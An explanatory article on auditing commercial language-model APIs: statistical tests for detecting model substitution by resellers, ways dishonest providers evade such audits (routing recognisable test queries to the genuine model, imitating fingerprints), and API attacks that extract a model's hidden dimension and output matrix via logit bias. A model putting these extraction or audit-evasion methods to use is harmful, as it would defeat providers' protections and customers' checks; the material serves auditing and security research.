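
Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and every reply is one token. The reference model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the endpoint answers "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.68, two endpoint replies with probability 0.52, and one reply from each with probability 0.56. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero for identical models.

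Two sets of replies from identical models will differ slightly by chance, so the tester calculates a p-value by shuffling replies between the sets, as in the earlier card-dealing example.

With a Hamming kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between how often the two models put each token at each position. If only one model starts its replies with a greeting, every later token shifts position, so MMD² can be large even when the replies are otherwise the same. The test can therefore detect that outputs differ, but it doesn't identify the cause.

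### Ranking one reply among many

Collecting several replies to the same prompt costs money and may alert a dishonest provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply to each prompt from the provider, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. But the tester must be able to run the model the provider claims to serve locally, which limits the method to models with public weights.

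For each prompt, the tester generates many replies with the local model, then scores them and the endpoint's reply. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the local model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. If the four tokens of a reply ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4, or 0.45. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and found that this one separated models best.

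The tester then works out where the endpoint's reply falls among the m local ones:

r = (number of local replies with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose there are ten local replies, and the endpoint's reply scores higher than seven of them and ties with two. If U is 0.5, r is (7 + 0.5 × 2)/10, or 0.8.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution, so every value of r is equally likely. Over many prompts, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n values depart from an even spread:

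ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

where r(i) is the i-th smallest value. With five prompts, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.017, the lowest possible result. The values 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.567, and the p-value is below 0.05. In the second case, the endpoint keeps choosing words that the local model considers unlikely. Values bunched near zero would fail the test too, and a lower sampling temperature could cause that.

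With a fixed number of requests, Zhu and colleagues detected more substitutions with this test than with MMD. The substitutes included compressed and fine-tuned versions of a model, a version with a hidden jailbreaking prompt, and entirely different models. But they used the same sampling parameters for both models being compared, and a customer often cannot be sure that a commercial service's parameters match.

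### Honest providers that serve one model in different ways

Providers choose their own temperature settings, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a wider, composite null hypothesis: that at least one legitimate configuration of the claimed model could have produced the replies.

Mei and colleagues recalibrated two rival methods, Model Equality Testing and the rank test, to tolerate the same 16 to 18 configurations. With 200 requests, neither could then detect a provider that replaced 10% of short replies with those of a cheaper model. These were adapted versions, so the originals might do better elsewhere. Some loss of sensitivity is hard to avoid, though, because a test that tolerates more variation will also miss more substitutions.

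Their own method, API-TAIL, relies on the fact that changing a setting makes all the replies slightly more or less typical of the model, whereas occasionally substituting another model makes a few replies very untypical. The method has three steps.

1. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each reply. A token's surprisal, s, is minus its log-probability. The score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², where H is the surprisal the model expects at that point, σ² is its variance, and the sums run over the tokens of the reply. If a reply has a total surprisal of 75 when the model expected 45, with a standard deviation of 8, z is 3.75.
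2. The tester adjusts the temperature used in the scoring until the scores average about zero. This absorbs most of the shift that a provider's settings cause.
3. The tester counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many. The threshold comes from running the same procedure on locally generated replies under every legitimate configuration. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 7 out of 200.

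Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions.

API-TAIL did worst when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With longer replies, it caught this substitute 69% of the time when the replies came from one provider, but almost never when they came from the developer's own platform. So how a provider serves a model can affect the test as much as which release it serves.

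The verdict also depends on which configurations the tester lists as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition penalties from their list, the method wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and even with the full list the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, so a tester still has to find out what caused a flag.

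### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

The rank test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights, which the owners of GPT and Claude do not publish. *KBF* ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint"), which first appeared in May 2026, describes a method that needs only access to the official endpoint.

Testers can use questions about moderately obscure facts to help identify a model. Almost every model gives the correct height of Mount Everest, and no model reliably gives the correct height of every minor hill. In between are facts about which a model gives the same answer every time, even if the answer is wrong. If a model always puts the height of a certain hill at 1,412 metres when the true figure is 1,390, for example, another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. Researchers also use factual recall to estimate how many parameters a model has.

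To build a fingerprint, the tester has the official model propose obscure numerical facts, asks about each one under several prompts and settings, and keeps only the questions with stable answers. The tester then asks the official model these questions again and counts how often its answers differ from the stored ones. The upper end of a one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated from this count, gives a cautious upper bound on how often the official model's answers change. Finally, the tester asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and uses a binomial test to check whether its answers differ from the stored ones more often than that bound allows.

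Suppose the official model differs from its stored answers on 4 of 200 questions. The upper bound on its disagreement rate is then 5.7%, and the suspect endpoint must differ from the stored answers on at least 18 questions (9%) before the p-value falls below 0.05. A completely different model would normally differ on many more. When Fang and colleagues compared four models, each reproduced between 44% and 79% of another's boundary answers, which means at least 40 mismatches in 200.

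Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of an endpoint against itself. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%, by the calculation used earlier for a chatbot with no observed failures. Another 28 checks in September 2026, with newer models and new questions, also produced no false alarms.

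Fang and colleagues then added role prompts, retrieved documents and different temperatures to five models. Their method detected all 60 substitutions, with no false alarms in 30 honest trials. Model Equality Testing also detected all 60, but flagged 29 of the 30 honest trials. Most of those alarms were probably correct by the test's own definition, because a role prompt changes the distribution of replies, but they don't help a customer who wants to know whether a reseller is cheating.

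In a field test, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models, and two were close to the decision threshold. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheap version failed on five of them and the expensive version on one, as one would expect if some resellers were cutting costs. Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe a flag as an inconsistency whose cause requires independent evidence.

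### Watching one endpoint over time

A tester can check whether an endpoint has changed since last week by comparing its replies with last week's. This doesn't require an official copy of the model, but frequent testing has to be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities returned for the most likely tokens.

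These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other users' requests affect the arithmetic. The tester therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log-probability in the two periods, and takes the mean absolute difference:

S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here a(i) and b(i) are the averages for token i last week and this week, and n is the number of tokens. If "Hello" moved from −0.50 to −0.62 and "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.04, S is (0.12 + 0.16)/2, or 0.14. Shuffling the replies between the two weeks gives a p-value.

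In experiments on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (one adjustment of the weights after one training example). It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

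Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They contacted four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Nobody has therefore confirmed what the 37 changes were. New hardware, a new system prompt and a new model can all change the log-probabilities. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

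The method gives a date from which to start an investigation, which most users who complain about declining quality don't have. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Providers can also remove that access or raise the cost of the test. OpenAI did the latter on 24 September 2025, when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A provider could also change how long replies tend to be without affecting the first token.

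### The shadow-API audit

The largest published case of suspected substitution involves services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the models' owners do not offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. They sell access on their own credentials and do not disclose where they send requests.

Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, and 21 of those projects used at least one shadow API. By searching GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, they identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

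They then examined three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini endpoint had a harmfulness score of 0.90, compared with about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. A researcher who tested the model through a shadow API would therefore have underestimated how easily people can misuse it.

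Zhang and colleagues treat differences in accuracy, safety, delay or Model Equality Testing results as evidence that an endpoint does not reproduce the official one, but these differences do not identify the cause or the model behind it. They report evidence of substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then the match supports the identification without proving it. They call this a "deceptive model claim", meaning that the evidence does not fit what the seller advertises, whether or not the seller intended to deceive.

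The fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

| Model sold | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
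| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |

Some of these mismatches are more suspicious than others. A provider would save a lot of money by serving a small open model as GPT-5, but would lose money by serving GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini. The second mismatch may therefore be a fingerprinting error between two closely related models. The mismatch between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o may have the same explanation.

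LLMmap's identification of the two "GPT-5" endpoints as GLM-4-9B is doubtful. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Small open models do very badly on these problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.3% when Zhang and colleagues ran it, so GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have answered all of them. The services may have sent hard questions to a stronger model. They may also have used a model that was not in LLMmap's database, in which case LLMmap would still have returned the nearest entry, however far away it was.

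The Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints had fingerprints that matched the advertised model on all three services, but their medical accuracy had fallen by more than half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced.

The number of genuine failures among the 11 depends on how often LLMmap raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six endpoints whose models they knew and measured a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%. It also matched all eight official endpoints correctly. But in tests by Fang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. The correction used earlier for imperfect judges gives a true substitution rate of about 47% with Zhang and colleagues' false-alarm rate and 23% with Fang and colleagues' rate. Either substitution rate would be alarming. Zhang and colleagues do not extend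 their results to the 14 services they did not test in this way.

Model Equality Testing provides some separate support. It found a difference from the official endpoint in 40 of 66 comparisons, but those results cannot show which model was answering by the audit's rule.

### How a dishonest provider can avoid detection

A reseller can send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the cheaper model had to handle 15% to 34% of requests before their test detected the substitution 95% of the time. For substitutes similar in quality to the claimed model, the range was 22% to 55%.

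If the tester knows which substitute is in use, the share of diverted requests is roughly

(endpoint's mismatch rate − reference's mismatch rate) / (substitute's mismatch rate − reference's mismatch rate)

Suppose the reference model disagrees with its own stored answers 2% of the time, the substitute disagrees with them 42% of the time, and the endpoint 12%. The estimated share of the endpoint's answers that come from the substitute is (12 − 2)/(42 − 2), or 25%. If the formula uses the wrong substitute, the estimate will be wrong.

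Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also try to identify the substitute. Their method, IRIS, asks an endpoint for random digits or strings, because each model's random output has its own biases. A classifier trained on replies from known models then estimates which of them is answering and how often. For pairs of models that were different enough to test, IRIS detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of requests were diverted, and it estimated the diverted share to within four percentage points when the substitute was one of the known models.

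All these estimates assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that recognises the tester's questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. LLMmap's fixed questions are easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using ordinary user prompts, and Fang and colleagues by generating new factual questions, but a provider could still detect either kind of test.

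Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its outputs. Mei and colleagues include some quantised versions in their list of legitimate configurations, and on short replies their method also passed endpoints that stored weights in only four bits. IRIS, by contrast, flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software. The two methods could give opposite verdicts on one endpoint and both be correct, because they define "the same model" differently. A contract that specifies the precision of the weights would settle which definition applies.

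A provider can also imitate a fingerprint. GhostPrint, a 2026 study cited by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, showed that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprinting tests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also accept that a good enough surrogate (a model built to reproduce another system's outputs) could pass both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence than failing them.

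Imitation is harder if the provider cooperates with an auditor in advance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secret watermark in the short reasoning summaries that some services show beside an answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains an add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often. The pattern would be hard to copy without the list. But the check covers only the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the promised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

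### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Sometimes a tester can identify a model without any statistics. Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that the launch post gave prices and benchmark scores but did not mention that the model was built on another company's work.

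Within hours, a developer named Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program on the user's computer that records outgoing requests. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, one request contained the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere makes Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "rl" commonly stands for reinforcement learning.

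The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees who examined the model themselves. Composer 2's tokenizer also matched Kimi's. A match is much more likely if Composer 2 came from Kimi than if Cursor built it from scratch, because a company that continues training an existing model usually keeps its tokenizer. The match is weaker evidence than the identifier, since related models often share a tokenizer and an unrelated developer can adopt an existing one.

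The identifier was not proof, since an engineer could have left an old one in place by mistake, though Cursor had little reason to put another company's name on its own model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, acknowledged the connection within hours. Moonshot said in a public statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

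Fynn had concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Fynn was right about the base model, but according to the technical report, Cursor also continued its general training on a large, mostly code dataset before the reinforcement learning. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model had gone into the Kimi base. The identifier revealed the base model but not how much Cursor had changed it.

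Model Equality Testing would not have exposed the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers received the model that Cursor called Composer 2, so there was no substitution to detect. Comparing it with the original Kimi K2.5 would probably have shown a difference, because Cursor's training had changed the outputs. A fingerprint might have matched Kimi most closely, but that would have been much weaker evidence than the identifier and Cursor's admission.

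Finding the identifier also took some luck. Fynn said that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and VentureBeat reports that Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

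## Estimating a model's dimensions and size from its outputs

Fingerprints can match an endpoint to a model that the tester already knows. They help less with a closed model such as GPT-5.5, whose owner does not publish its architecture, parameter count or weights. Researchers have tried two main ways to work out such a model's dimensions and size. One uses linear algebra to find the width of the model's last layer, and OpenAI has confirmed its results on five models. The other infers the model's total size from how many obscure questions it answers correctly. For GPT-5.5, the second method has produced estimates from about 1 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on how the researchers scored the answers and which models they used for comparison.

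### Why outputs reveal the hidden dimension

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector v. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, h. The model then multiplies v by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

z = Wv

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension, h. Meta's open model LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

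A toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows why this matters. Let the rows of W be (2, 1) for token A, (1, 2) for B, (0, 1) for C, (1, 0) for D and (2, −2) for E. If a prompt produces the hidden vector (2, 1), the logit of A is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Four prompts might give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
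| 2 | (1, −2) | 0 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 10 | 11 | 4 | 3 | −2 |

The tester cannot see the hidden vectors, but can see that the logits for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2. The logits for prompt 4 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, −2). The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is two, the same as the hidden dimension, and sending more prompts does not change it.

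With thousands of rows, the tester finds the rank by computing singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. In the table, the singular values are 7.1 and 7.1 for the first two prompts, 12.2, 7.1 and 0 for the first three, and 17.8, 11.6, 0 and 0 for all four.

With a real model, rounding leaves the later values tiny instead of zero, so the tester looks for the sharpest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

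### Recovering dimensions from OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) applied this argument to commercial services at about the same time. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities rather than logits, and only for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose.

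Carlini and colleagues used a large bias B to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token R that the model already preferred. If y stands for the log-probabilities that came back, then for each boosted token i

z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

If token i is given a bias of 20 and the returned log-probabilities are −1 for i and −13 for R, then i's original logit is 8 below R's. Subtracting R's value from i's cancels the unknown constant that separates log-probabilities from logits, and the matrix of these differences still has rank at most h.

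At four tokens per request, a complete set of logits for one prompt takes 25,000 requests if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Finding only the hidden dimension, h, takes far fewer requests per prompt, because the tester needs logits for just over h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The tester repeats this for just over h prompts, so a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes about a million requests in total.

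Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

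OpenAI confirmed that all five estimated dimensions were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the output matrix only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues had no such agreement and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, based on a sharp drop in the singular values of its outputs. Outsiders cannot compare this estimate with the figure OpenAI confirmed privately.

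A claim about a model's hidden dimension is a claim about its internal mechanism, and black-box access was enough to establish it. The evidence is unusually strong because the provider confirmed the result.

### What the rank argument assumes

The calculation works only if the last step from hidden vector to logits is a single matrix multiplication and the vocabulary is larger than the hidden dimension. Nearly all current language models meet both conditions, but a provider could invalidate the calculation by adding a non-linear step near the end.

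The hidden vectors must also vary in every available direction. If every prompt to the toy model produced a multiple of (2, 1), the rank would be one and the tester would underestimate the dimension. GPT-2 Small, an old open model, has 768 dimensions, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many. The rank is therefore a lower bound on the hidden dimension.

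All the logits must come from one model. If a router sends some prompts to a second model, the combined table can have a rank as high as the sum of the two hidden dimensions. Copies of the same model can also cause problems. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave several slightly different sets of probabilities for the same request, perhaps because the copies ran on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unboosted in every request and used the gap between those tokens' log-probabilities to identify which copy had answered, so they could separate the results by copy.

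A provider can also deliberately mislead testers about a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding dimensions filled with faint random noise, which did not materially change its predictions.

### Why the output matrix stays partly unknown

The same singular-value calculation yields a version of the output matrix, but not necessarily the one the provider stores. In the toy model, suppose someone doubles the first column of W and halves the first entry of every hidden vector. Token A's row becomes (4, 1), the first prompt's hidden vector becomes (1, 1), and A's logit is still 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5. The other logits also stay the same.

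In general, for any invertible h × h matrix G,

Wv = (WG)(G⁻¹v)

so W and WG fit the observed logits equally well. A tester who recovers WG does not know G. To check their extracted matrices, Carlini and colleagues had to find the G that best aligned each one with OpenAI's real weights. After alignment, the typical error was below 0.0007. In their tests on open models, randomly initialised weights had an error of about 0.02.

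Even a perfect copy of W would reproduce only a small part of the model. LLaMA 7B's output matrix has about 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers contain non-linear steps.

### Why width does not give size

Models with the same hidden dimension can have different parameter counts, because they can have different numbers of layers or several experts in each layer. So gpt-3.5-turbo may not have about 7 billion parameters, even though its hidden dimension appears to be 4,096, the same as LLaMA 7B's.

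A formula in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. For a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, it comes to roughly

P = 2Vh + 13Lh²

where P is the number of parameters, V the size of the vocabulary and L the number of layers. Of the 13 in the second term, 10.5 comes from the feed-forward part of each layer, which is the part that a mixture-of-experts model duplicates. The table applies the formula to three designs that all have a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000.

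| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 32 layers | 7.8 billion |
| 64 layers | 14.8 billion |
| 32 layers with eight experts each | 47.3 billion |

The rank test would give 4,096 for all three. Wider models tend to have more parameters, so the hidden dimension is some evidence of size, but the inference relies on a correlation rather than algebra.

### After the interfaces changed

Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to the affected companies before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. One defence was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. This would not have stopped the attack completely, because a tester who sees only text can raise a token's bias until it replaces the most likely token in the output. The bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of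 this method needed 3.7 requests per logit, while the original attack needed a quarter of a request.

By July 2026, according to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers had removed logit bias and returned a log-probability only for the token that the model actually produced. Some endpoints were more generous when Chauvin and colleagues monitored them in 2025. Ellis and colleagues designed an attack called NightVision for the stricter interface. It has three steps:

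1. The tester writes thousands of strange prompts, for example from emoji, Braille and Arabic characters, which leave the model very unsure what comes next.
2. The tester sends each prompt many times at temperature 2 and records every token that appears, with its log-probability.
3. The tester keeps the tokens that have appeared under all of a large group of prompts, arranges their log-probabilities in a table and looks for the drop in its singular values.

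The second step is very expensive. If a model chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, a tester with 20,000 prompts would have to sample each prompt about a million times to give any particular token even a 37% chance of appearing at least once for every prompt. Ellis and colleagues reduce the cost by discarding awkward prompts, but a typical attack still uses about 400 billion tokens. At the input prices given earlier, that would cost about $20,000 for Qwen3.5-9B and $2 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

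The results are also much less exact. On 32 open models, the average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. NightVision found the exact value for four models and came within 10% for twelve, but it missed some by 49% to 64%. When the tester has too few samples, the table does not reach full rank, and the result is only a lower bound. With response times added, the tester can also estimate depth and parameter count, but the errors are about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters, even when the hidden dimension is known. Ellis and colleagues have not tested NightVision on a commercial service, and the largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters.

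### Estimating size from obscure facts

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, published Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), a set of 1,400 factual questions for estimating the size of closed models from their text replies alone. A model can compute 17 × 24 from a rule, but its weights must store any fact it cannot deduce, such as the year a small museum opened. Each weight can hold only a limited amount of information, so a model that stores F unrelated facts of b bits each, at no more than c bits per parameter, needs at least F × b/c parameters.

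This bound cannot produce a useful estimate by itself. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturgeon and Chan, 2026), a replication of Li's work, lists published values of c ranging from 1.4 to 3.6 bits. More importantly, 1,400 answers of 20 bits each total 28,000 bits, which a model with 14,000 parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. The method instead treats the questions as a sample of everything a model knows and relies on the tendency of larger models to know more.

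Li divided the questions into seven tiers of 200, ranging in difficulty from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada). Li used six models of increasing capability to define the first six tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The last tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average result across the seven tiers.

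A later revision fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of parameters in billions. A closed model that scores 56% would have an estimated 100 billion parameters, because (0.56 − 0.242)/0.159 is 2 and 10² is 100. For mixture-of-experts models, N includes the parameters of all the experts, which predicts factual knowledge better than counting only the parameters active for each token.

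The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). But the largest model is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and a line can fit such a wide range well while missing individual models by a factor of two or three. Li measured these errors by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the predictions within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three.

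The method has a clear advantage over ordinary benchmarks because open models' knowledge of obscure facts, at a fixed size, has hardly improved since 2023. Sturgeon and Chan confirmed this in several reanalyses. Over the same period, open models of a given size have become much better at reasoning, so a calibration based on older models' reasoning scores would overestimate the size of a new model.

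### What a twofold error means for a closed model

The revised estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The intervals overlap so much that the estimates do not show which model is larger. More than a quarter of the predictions for open models were off by more than a factor of two. A tester could fairly report that GPT-5.5 answers questions about obscure facts about as well as the fitted line predicts for an open model of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

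Even that extrapolates the line well beyond its data, because no model in the calibration set has more than 1.6 trillion parameters. Li also excluded open models that refused an abnormal number of questions or that later training had damaged. The error figures do not cover such models, and outsiders may not know whether a closed model has either problem.

### What else changes the score

Doubling a model's size raises its expected score by only 4.8 percentage points. Anything else that moves the score by five points therefore changes the size estimate by a factor of about two.

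Refusals can have a much larger effect because they earn no credit, even when the model knows the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Taken literally, the formula gives 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. But in the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%.

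The method can even rank models in the wrong order by size. DeepSeek's open models V4 Flash and V4 Pro have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, but with their reasoning modes off, the method estimates 1.5 trillion for Flash and 181 billion for Pro. With reasoning on, the estimate for Pro rises to 2.2 trillion, although its weights are the same.

The score also depends on training data, since a model cannot recall a fact that was not in the data. A developer who trains mainly on code and synthetic exercises could produce a large model with a low score. Training on the questions themselves, which Li has published, would probably make the score too high for the model's size. A product that searches the web could also answer questions whose answers are not in its weights, so testers should switch search off or use an endpoint without it.

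Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, has a less predictable effect. It might help a small model store more facts than its size would suggest, though the model's capacity still limits how many. Li tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, overestimating the 70-billion-parameter model at 119 billion and underestimating the 32-billion-parameter model at 16 billion, so these results don't show a consistent bias.

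### The corrections

Li's original paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative tier scores with zero.

This affected small models most. A model that gets 10% of a hard tier right and 80% wrong should score −70%, but the code gave it zero. Raising the small models' scores flattened the fitted line, so each extra point of score corresponded to a larger increase in estimated size. As a result, the estimates for the highest-scoring models were much larger than the paper's stated rule would give.

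Sturgeon and Chan also identified 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, such as questions about researchers who share a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They do not endorse the new figure either. They see the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, though they confirmed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of model size.

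Li accepted the criticisms, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days and that nobody had reviewed the work before publication. In the same reply, Li showed that estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and calibration set. Li concluded that IKP "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present.

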